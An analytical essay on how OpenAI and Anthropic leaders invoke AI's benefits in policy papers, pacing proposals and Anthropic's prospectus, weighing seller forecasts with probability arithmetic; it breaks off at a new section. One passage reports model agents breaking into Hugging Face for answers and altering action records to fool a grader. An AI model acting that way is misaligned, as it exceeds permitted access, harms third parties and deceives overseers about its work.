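### "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists proposals for a public wealth fund, social programmes that respond quickly to need, and faster expansion of the electricity grid. The paper also covers shorter workweeks and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026), and calls for data centres to pay their own energy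 costs.

Here OpenAI used the promise to argue for more government. In 2025 Lehane warned that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could keep people from enjoying the benefits of AI. A year later OpenAI wrote that small policy changes "won't be enough" to make sure AI benefits everyone. The two views are compatible, since a government can be both too slow with permits and too weak on social insurance. But in the second, OpenAI acknowledged that abundance may not reach people on its own, which Altman mostly passes over in his essays on computing power.

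Reactions to OpenAI's paper were mixed. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, quotes Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office. Velasco called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought the paper deserved serious attention, because most governments still treat AI as a technology problem and miss the economic change. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, said that senators had heard most of the ideas in 2023 and 2024, and that a mechanism for carrying them out was missing. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, criticizes the paper as marketing from a company facing tougher competition and an expected share offering.

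Anton Leicht charged that the paper was cover for "regulatory nihilism". He argued that ideas such as a wealth fund or a shorter workweek would change society a great deal and need years of political effort, so they won't happen just because a company has suggested them. A legislator might still put off an ordinary safety bill because these larger changes seem to be coming. The paper would then help OpenAI avoid regulation even if every idea in it were good.

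This fits the wealth fund better than some of the other proposals. The paper also supports audits of AI companies and accident reporting, which legislators could require fairly soon. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, praised these proposals and called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones.

OpenAI had already described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to improve them. That is a reasonable answer to people who found the paper vague, but not to Leicht, who wanted the AI industry to put its political money and lobbying skill behind such an agenda. OpenAI, which had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion the year before, instead offered research grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In June it reported more than 400 responses and said it was choosing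 whom to fund.

Leading the Future, a political action committee, supports policies that the AI industry favors. Goldman reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is its biggest donor and that people consider Lehane a force behind it. The committee opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety and transparency law. Calvin objected that the committee was attacking politicians for policies OpenAI now endorsed.

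Calvin has his own dispute with the company, which he accuses of trying to intimidate Encode during the debate over another California safety bill. Brockman's donations are also not a decision by OpenAI. But a campaign against a legislator costs much more than a paper and can end the legislator's career. If Leading the Future began to support candidates who want audits and accident reports, Leicht's accusation would be much harder to believe.

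## The same promises in the 2026 calls to slow down

In 2025, the year Anthropic asked Washington for 50 gigawatts of new power, Amodei said he would accept economic growth of 9 percent a year instead of 10 as insurance against AI's risks. An economy growing at 9 percent takes about 11 years to reach the size it would reach in 10 years at 10 percent, so people would have to wait only about a year longer to become just as rich. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he was still promising cures for most major diseases.

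### How Amodei's view of speed changed

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on AI's risks, on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He asked governments for simple rules that burdened companies as little as possible, and thought much stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence of danger. He thought AI might build its successor without human help in as little as one to two years. Yet he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI was too simple to build for this to work, and that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down. Semafor summarised his advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

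In June, two of his colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, went a little further. SiliconANGLE (2026) presented their post as a call for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown. But in the sentence quoted by manton (2026) in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, they say only that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". The blogger adds that a pause would be convenient for a company whose existing products were bringing in billions.

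The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. He did not ask companies to develop models more slowly.

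He did ask drug regulators to move faster. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he warned that AI would "jam or overload" the system unless governments reformed it. He suggested that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. He also suggested synthetic control arms, which replace some of a trial's untreated patients with existing data.

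Such a queue would weaken the case for building AI fast, because delaying a model does less harm if the drugs it helps to find would have to wait anyway. Amodei does not draw this conclusion himself.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons to go slower. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

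The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit flaws in software. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that the model's agents began to communicate through a shared software repository. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for some of the answers, and tried to trick the automated grader by altering the record of their actions. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, behaving just as badly, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

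The incident is the better-documented reason, and Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe ones at Anthropic. Outsiders find it harder to check how much AI speeds up AI research. When Anthropic raised the subject in June, the computer scientist Mark Riedl called it a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Another sceptic, Giansiracusa, thought the growing share of code written by AI showed only that the technology was helpful. Demirer and colleagues support his doubt with their finding that developers produced far more code but only 30 percent more releases. But the sceptics spoke before the autumn's mathematical results, which are good evidence that the models improved quickly, though they don't show why.

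Amodei also changed his mind about what people could do with more time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models behave in ways worth studying, and he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

He changed his estimates of the danger and of the value of time, but his promise of cures stayed the same. If his estimate of 5 to 10 years to cure most major diseases does not already include the slowdown, and the slowdown delays cures by its full length, one or two extra years would make the estimate 6 to 12 years.

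### What he proposes

Amodei's plan begins with embedding evaluators at Anthropic from groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges, company laptops, and much the same permissions as its internal risk teams. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such evaluators, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to go slower.

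The evaluators need independence as well as access. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. thezvi praises the commitment but says AI companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

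Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of these agreements, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

He would first seek narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement could come later. The Indian Express reports that he considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify. He wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years by restricting chip exports and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. He thinks this would leave more room to negotiate.

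In November Amodei proposed making the speed limit American law. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Companies could still use AI to write routine code for their own research, as they have for years. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that under his last principle, authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities.

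A 90-day wait would delay AI by less than 90 days per model, because researchers could keep working with older models. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very uncertain results, and they assume that the waiting rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

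Lifland considers this delay too short for safety, but a short delay also means losing few benefits. If Amodei's cures depend on AI at about that level, and each month of delay in AI delays the cures by a month, they would reach patients about five months late. Anyone who opposes the waiting period because of the cures would have to show that those five months matter more than what people could learn about the models in that time.

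### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic also took two steps without waiting for a law. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay. The company wanted to bring the model closer to human values and make its weights, the numbers needed to copy it, harder to steal. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. The company says it will wait longer if the work is not good enough by January.

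Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. During that time it can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe.

A 14-day wait for every new model may slow AI more than the six-week pretraining delay. Lifland expects the pretraining delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Much of the progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic keeps doing smaller-scale research. The 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

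Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. It also points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay in October, and that new products kept coming out. Embedded evaluators could answer the first objection if they had access to the training schedule and could publish what they found. The product launches are consistent with pacing, which doesn't stop people from using existing models. But because customers therefore lost little, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up if safety required more.

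### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On the same day, 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and say that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening cyber defence. These are benefits of existing models, so they don't by themselves support building smarter ones.

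Altman and Brockman then propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people's own abilities grow. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

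To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *n* words, and the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, which means the model predicts better. Perplexity is precise, but it could miss some of the danger. After pretraining, developers train models by trial and error on long tasks, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also doesn't show at what point a model becomes too intelligent relative to people, so someone would still have to choose the limit.

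Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's proposal limits how capable it may become. People could lose much less or much more of AI's benefits under OpenAI's limit. Patients lose nothing if AI below the limit is enough to find a cure, but otherwise they must wait until somebody raises the limit, which might take decades.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In his own post, Altman wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more.

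### Too little, or too late to resume

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks the world needs many years to make the risk very small, whereas Amodei hopes that one or two years would accomplish a lot.

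Lifland quotes Amodei's sentence giving AI's "great benefits" as one of three reasons against a pause. Lifland doesn't dispute the benefits, but they don't persuade him to reject a pause, because he puts preventing existentially dangerous AI first until people know how to build it safely. thezvi asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, including China. If he would, his objection is really about rivals. If he wouldn't, he needs to explain why the benefits, or his confidence that AI can be safe, outweigh the remaining risk.

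In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Lifland's colleague Westover criticises rules that stop a company only when it cannot show that its model is safe. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so developers might get official approval for dangerous models. His criticism applies to OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's last principle, but much less to the waiting period, which applies even if nobody has found anything wrong.

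Part of the disagreement about benefits is whether a pause would postpone or destroy them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a commenter who sees a 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse, and who considers AI's potential secondary because hardly anything would do more than delay it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that this potential could be lost for good, because investors fund most of the current progress and it would be very hard to start again once they lost confidence. KatjaGrace (2026) had taken the opposite view about three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writing that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

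History mostly supports Grace. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times, though it took years. Today's companies also have products that people pay for, which would keep some investment going. But a recovery that takes ten years would come too late for someone with a fatal disease. wolajacy's argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause, but it has little force against a wait of 60 to 90 days, because investors would still have plenty to fund.

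Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially under the company currently in the lead. The American Conservative expects regulation to protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and he would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. This would exempt most start-ups, but not one that was about to catch up with Anthropic.

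### Washington and Beijing

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". This is the argument about rivals, which is separate from the promise of abundance. But Trump's administration has accepted some of the other ideas. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

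The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to preserve American dominance. The accusation is partly right, since Amodei openly wants a larger American lead. He may also sincerely want a safety agreement, but Chinese leaders have little reason to trust a proposal under which they would first fall further behind.

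China is less certain to overtake a slower United States than Trump's remark implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, an American slowdown would also slow them to some extent. The analysis concludes that limits on American companies' computing or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

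That conclusion supports modest pacing better than a long pause. A lead of six to seven months is shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, so he also needs Chinese development to slow, because of export controls, an agreement, or Chinese developers having no leader to follow.

### What the right speed depends on

Amodei promised major cures both when he thought slowing down was untenable and when he thought it was necessary. A simple calculation shows how the same promise can fit both views, using invented figures and counting only the lives of people alive today.

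Suppose a year of slower development lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 2 percentage points, provided that careful developers stay ahead. If a careless rival takes the lead instead, the chance rises by 3 points. Suppose also that AI's cures would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths, and that the whole year's delay reaches patients. Twenty million is 0.25 percent of 8 billion people, so the delay costs as many expected lives as an extra 0.25 points of extinction risk. If *p* is the probability that the careless rival takes the lead, going slower saves lives on balance when

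2 × (1 − *p*) − 3 × *p* > 0.25,

that is, when *p* is below 35 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Going slower saves lives if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 35 percent |
| The cures save 40 million lives a year | 30 percent |
| Only a quarter of the delay reaches patients | 39 percent |
| The year lowers the risk by 1 point instead of 2 | 19 percent |
| The careless rival raises the risk by 1 point instead of 3 | 58 percent |

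Doubling the promised benefit changes the case for slowing down much less than halving what safety researchers achieve in the year, or assuming a more careful rival. Two people who believe equally in the cures can still disagree about whether to slow down because they have different views of alignment research or China.

The size of the benefit matters most to someone who thinks the risk is tiny. If the year's delay lowered the risk by only 0.2 points, going slower would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even with no rival. But if only a quarter of that delay reached patients, going slower would save lives on balance as long as *p* was below about 4 percent.

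## The promise as told to investors: Anthropic's prospectus

Between Amodei's two essays on pacing, Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Anthropic had to describe its business, finances and risks to possible buyers in a prospectus. There it promised many of the same benefits that Amodei had promised in his essays, but buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus.

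### Liability for a prospectus

The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, SEC staff may ask a company to back up its claims. But the SEC does not vouch for the prospectus, and a notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it.

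Buyers can instead sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 because of such an error, the company could owe up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion on the whole offering.

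The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements, for example when meaningful warnings accompany them. This protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the predictions in its prospectus.

Courts still protect some opinions and forecasts that turn out to be wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Many courts also hold that specific warnings can keep a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. Lawyers therefore have good reason to write "we believe" and "potentially", and to list specific risks.

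Section 11 does not cover essays on websites, so readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* can't use it to sue Amodei if the cures the essay predicts are delayed.

### The same promises, less precisely

In the prospectus, Anthropic says AI could speed up science, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", according to LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests*. In a letter to shareholders, the founders say they started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

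Reuters had seen a draft of the prospectus in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Anthropic described "Powerful AI" in the draft as able to exceed top human experts. This is closer to Amodei's 2024 definition than to the looser one Anthropic gave the White House in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic also argued in the draft that AI could change the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

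The prospectus also covers the dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. The table compares his public statements with what Anthropic told investors.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years | AI could speed up science, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and others |
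| Growth | A "dream scenario" of 20 percent a year in the developing world | A "powerful lever for economic growth" |
| Danger | A 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Condition | "Everything goes right" | "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" |

"Could cure" and "potentially curing" express about the same certainty, but Amodei's September claim to the general public has a deadline of 2036. The prospectus gives investors less of a forecast because it sets no date by which to judge its claim.

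The purpose in the last row is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* quotes the warning, where Anthropic also declines to assure investors that "the expected positive impact" will follow. Amodei never guaranteed the benefits in the essays either.

The warning also doesn't show that he privately doubts the cures. Whether he is 80 percent or 30 percent sure that most major diseases will have cures by 2036, a sensible lawyer would remove that date from the prospectus, because printing it would sell few extra shares and might lead to a lawsuit if it turned out to be wrong.

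Amodei was bolder in the roadshow video, a recorded presentation for investors. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If we do this right, we can create an age of miracles." Section 11 doesn't cover a roadshow, but Section 12 of the same act does. Under Section 12, a seller can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. The bolder language may reflect the lower legal risk, though people also tend to use livelier language in a video than in a legal document.

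Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company also plays down the danger by mentioning it briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. If he is right, investors got a toned-down version of both the promise and the warning.

### What investors learned about speed

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That gives it a commercial reason to build quickly, even if AI never cures any diseases. Its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop buying at any time.

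In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic also warns investors that AI-driven development could move faster than its ability to test new models and make them safe. In an amended November filing, it added that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. No current model had reached the threshold, but the company admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. It does not currently expect that Claude could safely create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

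Amodei's calls for pacing are compatible with Anthropic's business plan if people stay in control at each step. But his proposed waiting period would restrict something Anthropic says it needs to compete, so the company has a strong commercial reason to want its rivals to face the same limit.

Anthropic's computing bills also put it under pressure to raise revenue. By 30 September it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $69.8 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the next year's payments would take all of it. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale, so it can pay for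 now, but it will need much more revenue to pay the later bills.

The company can't cancel several of these deals. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, six weeks, the length of Anthropic's later pretraining delay, cost about $4.3 billion whether or not Anthropic is training a new model. Since the same chips can serve customers, the commitments push Anthropic to sell more AI. It needs stronger models to do that only if customers won't buy enough of the existing ones.

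Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would take no other steps to pace development unless the rest of the industry did too. Amodei sounded less conditional on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure.

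The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic could hold back one of its models that it considered unsafe yet refuse to give up its lead just to slow the industry down. But someone who read only the listing-day message might expect a greater sacrifice than someone who read the filing. Section 11 does not cover the message because it came after the registration statement took effect. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay without waiting for anyone else, which fits the message better than it fits Mowshowitz's reading, although the delay was short.

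Ordinary shareholders can't use their votes to make Anthropic build AI faster, because the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Pressure to hurry would have to come from competitors, computing bills or the founders themselves.

### Are the benefits a sales pitch?

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors will pay that only if they expect enormous growth, and the promise of a technology that ends diseases and transforms the economy makes such growth easier to believe in. The promise also helps Anthropic hire, since many talented people would like to help cure cancer, and sell products such as Claude Science.

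It is harder to show that Anthropic shaped the promise to attract buyers. The Los Angeles Times calls the filing a fair example of a genre in which aspiration and disclaimers are equally normal. A company that skewed its forecasts to sell shares would probably give investors earlier dates than it gave everyone else, but Anthropic gave them no date in the passage on disease. That caution probably comes from the lawyers, so it is little evidence about whether Amodei wrote his essays as marketing.

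Anthropic also devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common, but hardly any company warns that its product might end humanity.

The warning is weaker evidence against the commercial reading than it seems. Amodei had publicly put the chance of destruction at 10 to 25 percent, so leaving out the risk might have misled investors. A warning can also work as an advertisement, because a model capable enough to threaten humanity should also be able to do business tasks such as accounting.

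But the warnings can also put buyers off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" the company's growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The filing also includes a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A company trying to advertise its caution would want to give an impressive figure for safety spending, but the September draft gave none. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week. The risk section looks mainly like protection against lawsuits, even if it also brought publicity.

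A prospectus from OpenAI would be a useful comparison, but the company filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and by the end of September Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead.

### Was the call for pacing marketing?

Alberto reported that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. Amodei published it more than three months after Anthropic's confidential filing and six weeks before the public one. A company preparing an IPO must be careful about promoting its shares, and an essay on safety draws attention to the company without mentioning the shares. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raises the possibility that investors would value Anthropic more highly because of its approach to safety.

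The timing alone proves little, because Anthropic was preparing the sale from June to November and anything Amodei wrote in those months would have appeared shortly before it. The July attack on Hugging Face also gave him a reason to write in September. Altman supported the call while his own company was backing away from a listing, so a share sale isn't the only reason to want frontier AI development to slow down.

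Calling for slower progress is also unlikely to help sell shares in a company that needs rapid growth to pay its bills. The commercial explanation makes more sense if investors expected a slowdown to bind every developer and preserve Anthropic's lead. The call would then do little harm to Anthropic's business until its rivals agreed to slow down.

On 30 November, after the sale, Amodei proposed a law to limit the speed of AI development, and Anthropic delayed its own training. He had little reason to keep arguing for a slower pace if the essay was only an advertisement for the sale. But the founders still had an interest in the share price, because the rules of the offering keep them from selling most of their shares for up to a year, and a reputation for caution might win customers for much longer. The evidence that pacing is more than an advertisement would be much stronger if Anthropic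 held back a finished model for safety reasons while its customers left for OpenAI.

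## How much weight to give a forecast from a seller

AI companies find it easier to raise money, hire staff and win over legislators when people believe that AI will cure diseases, so their leaders have a motive to predict that it will. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard the leaders' claims about human-level AI as marketing spin. But a motive for making a prediction doesn't make it false. A car dealer's praise for a car is weak evidence only because he would probably praise a bad car too.

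### How far a promise should move a belief

Suppose AI has 100 possible benefits, of which 20 will arrive. A reader who knows nothing else should give each one a 20 percent chance. If a seller promises 90 percent of the benefits that will arrive and 70 percent of those that won't, he makes 18 true promises and 56 false ones, so about 24 percent of his promises come true. Hearing him promise a benefit should raise the reader's estimate of its chance from 20 to about 24 percent.

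A more careful speaker promises 60 percent of the real benefits and 10 percent of the others. She makes 12 true promises and 8 false ones, so when she promises a benefit, readers should raise their confidence in it to 60 percent. She leaves out more of the real benefits than the seller does, but readers learn far more from each of her promises.

The general rule is

odds after the promise = odds before × (rate of promising if true / rate of promising if false).

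Before anyone makes a promise, the odds that the benefit is real are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The seller's promise multiplies those odds by about 1.3, and the careful speaker's multiplies them by 6. As long as the seller is slightly more likely to promise a real benefit than a false one, his promise can't count against the benefit. Altman's fundraising is a reason to give his promises less weight, but it isn't a reason to conclude that AI won't help to cure cancer.

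A promise from a speaker with nothing to sell is also weak evidence if she can't tell real benefits from false ones very well. If she promises 50 percent of the real benefits and 40 percent of the others, her promise again raises belief only to about 24 percent.

If three sellers with the same rates as the first promised the same benefit independently, belief would rise to about 35 percent. One seller repeating his own promise adds almost no evidence. The heads of AI companies read much the same research and compete for the same investors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent promises would be.

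Nobody knows the true rates for Amodei or Altman. A reader can still ask what each man would have said if the benefit were decades away, and how his earlier predictions turned out. The programmer Simon Willison similarly tends to ignore very optimistic statements from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he takes Anthropic's Jack Clark more seriously because Clark has long written an excellent newsletter.

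### Statements against interest

Silence from a seller can be more informative than a promise. The seller in the example doesn't mention 2 of the 20 real benefits and 24 of the 80 others. If he doesn't promise a benefit, the probability that it is real should therefore fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. This works only if nothing else explains the silence. Anthropic's lawyers, for instance, had good reason to keep dates out of its prospectus, so we can infer little about cures from the missing dates.

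An admission that hurts the speaker's own interests deserves even more weight. American courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement if the person who made it is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

Amodei's call to slow AI down is partly an admission against interest, because his company, Anthropic, sells AI and would risk slower growth. But he wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every rival has to slow down too, Anthropic keeps its lead and may save on training.

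Withdrawing a profitable model is stronger evidence that a chief executive thinks AI is dangerous than calling for a joint slowdown, as some invented rates show. Suppose an executive who thinks AI is dangerous has a 50 percent chance of calling for a joint slowdown, and one who doesn't has a 25 percent chance, because he wants to protect his lead. If an executive makes that call, a reader who thought the two opinions equally likely should become 67 percent sure that he thinks AI is dangerous. Now suppose the first executive has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing a profitable model without waiting for rivals, and the second has a 1 percent chance. If an executive does that, a reader who started out equally unsure should become 91 percent sure.

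Anthropic has taken some steps alone. In his November essay, Amodei says it has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gave an early example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it didn't want to start a race. If that was the main reason, it was an expensive decision, because ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. But Amodei told this story himself, in reply to a question about whether his company's mission was just marketing.

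The delay to pretraining in late 2026 was a smaller sacrifice, and some of the work also helps Anthropic commercially. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, which any company would want to do. thezvi considers Anthropic's record mixed because it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

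An admission also supports only what the speaker admits. Amodei's call for pacing is evidence that he thinks AI is dangerous, but it is little evidence about whether AI will deliver cures. His mention of cures is a small concession, because a person arguing for delay has a reason to play down what people would lose by waiting. But mentioning them also reassures customers and investors that the benefits are still coming.

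### What other fields have measured

Researchers have measured the effect of interest in fields where someone later checks the results.

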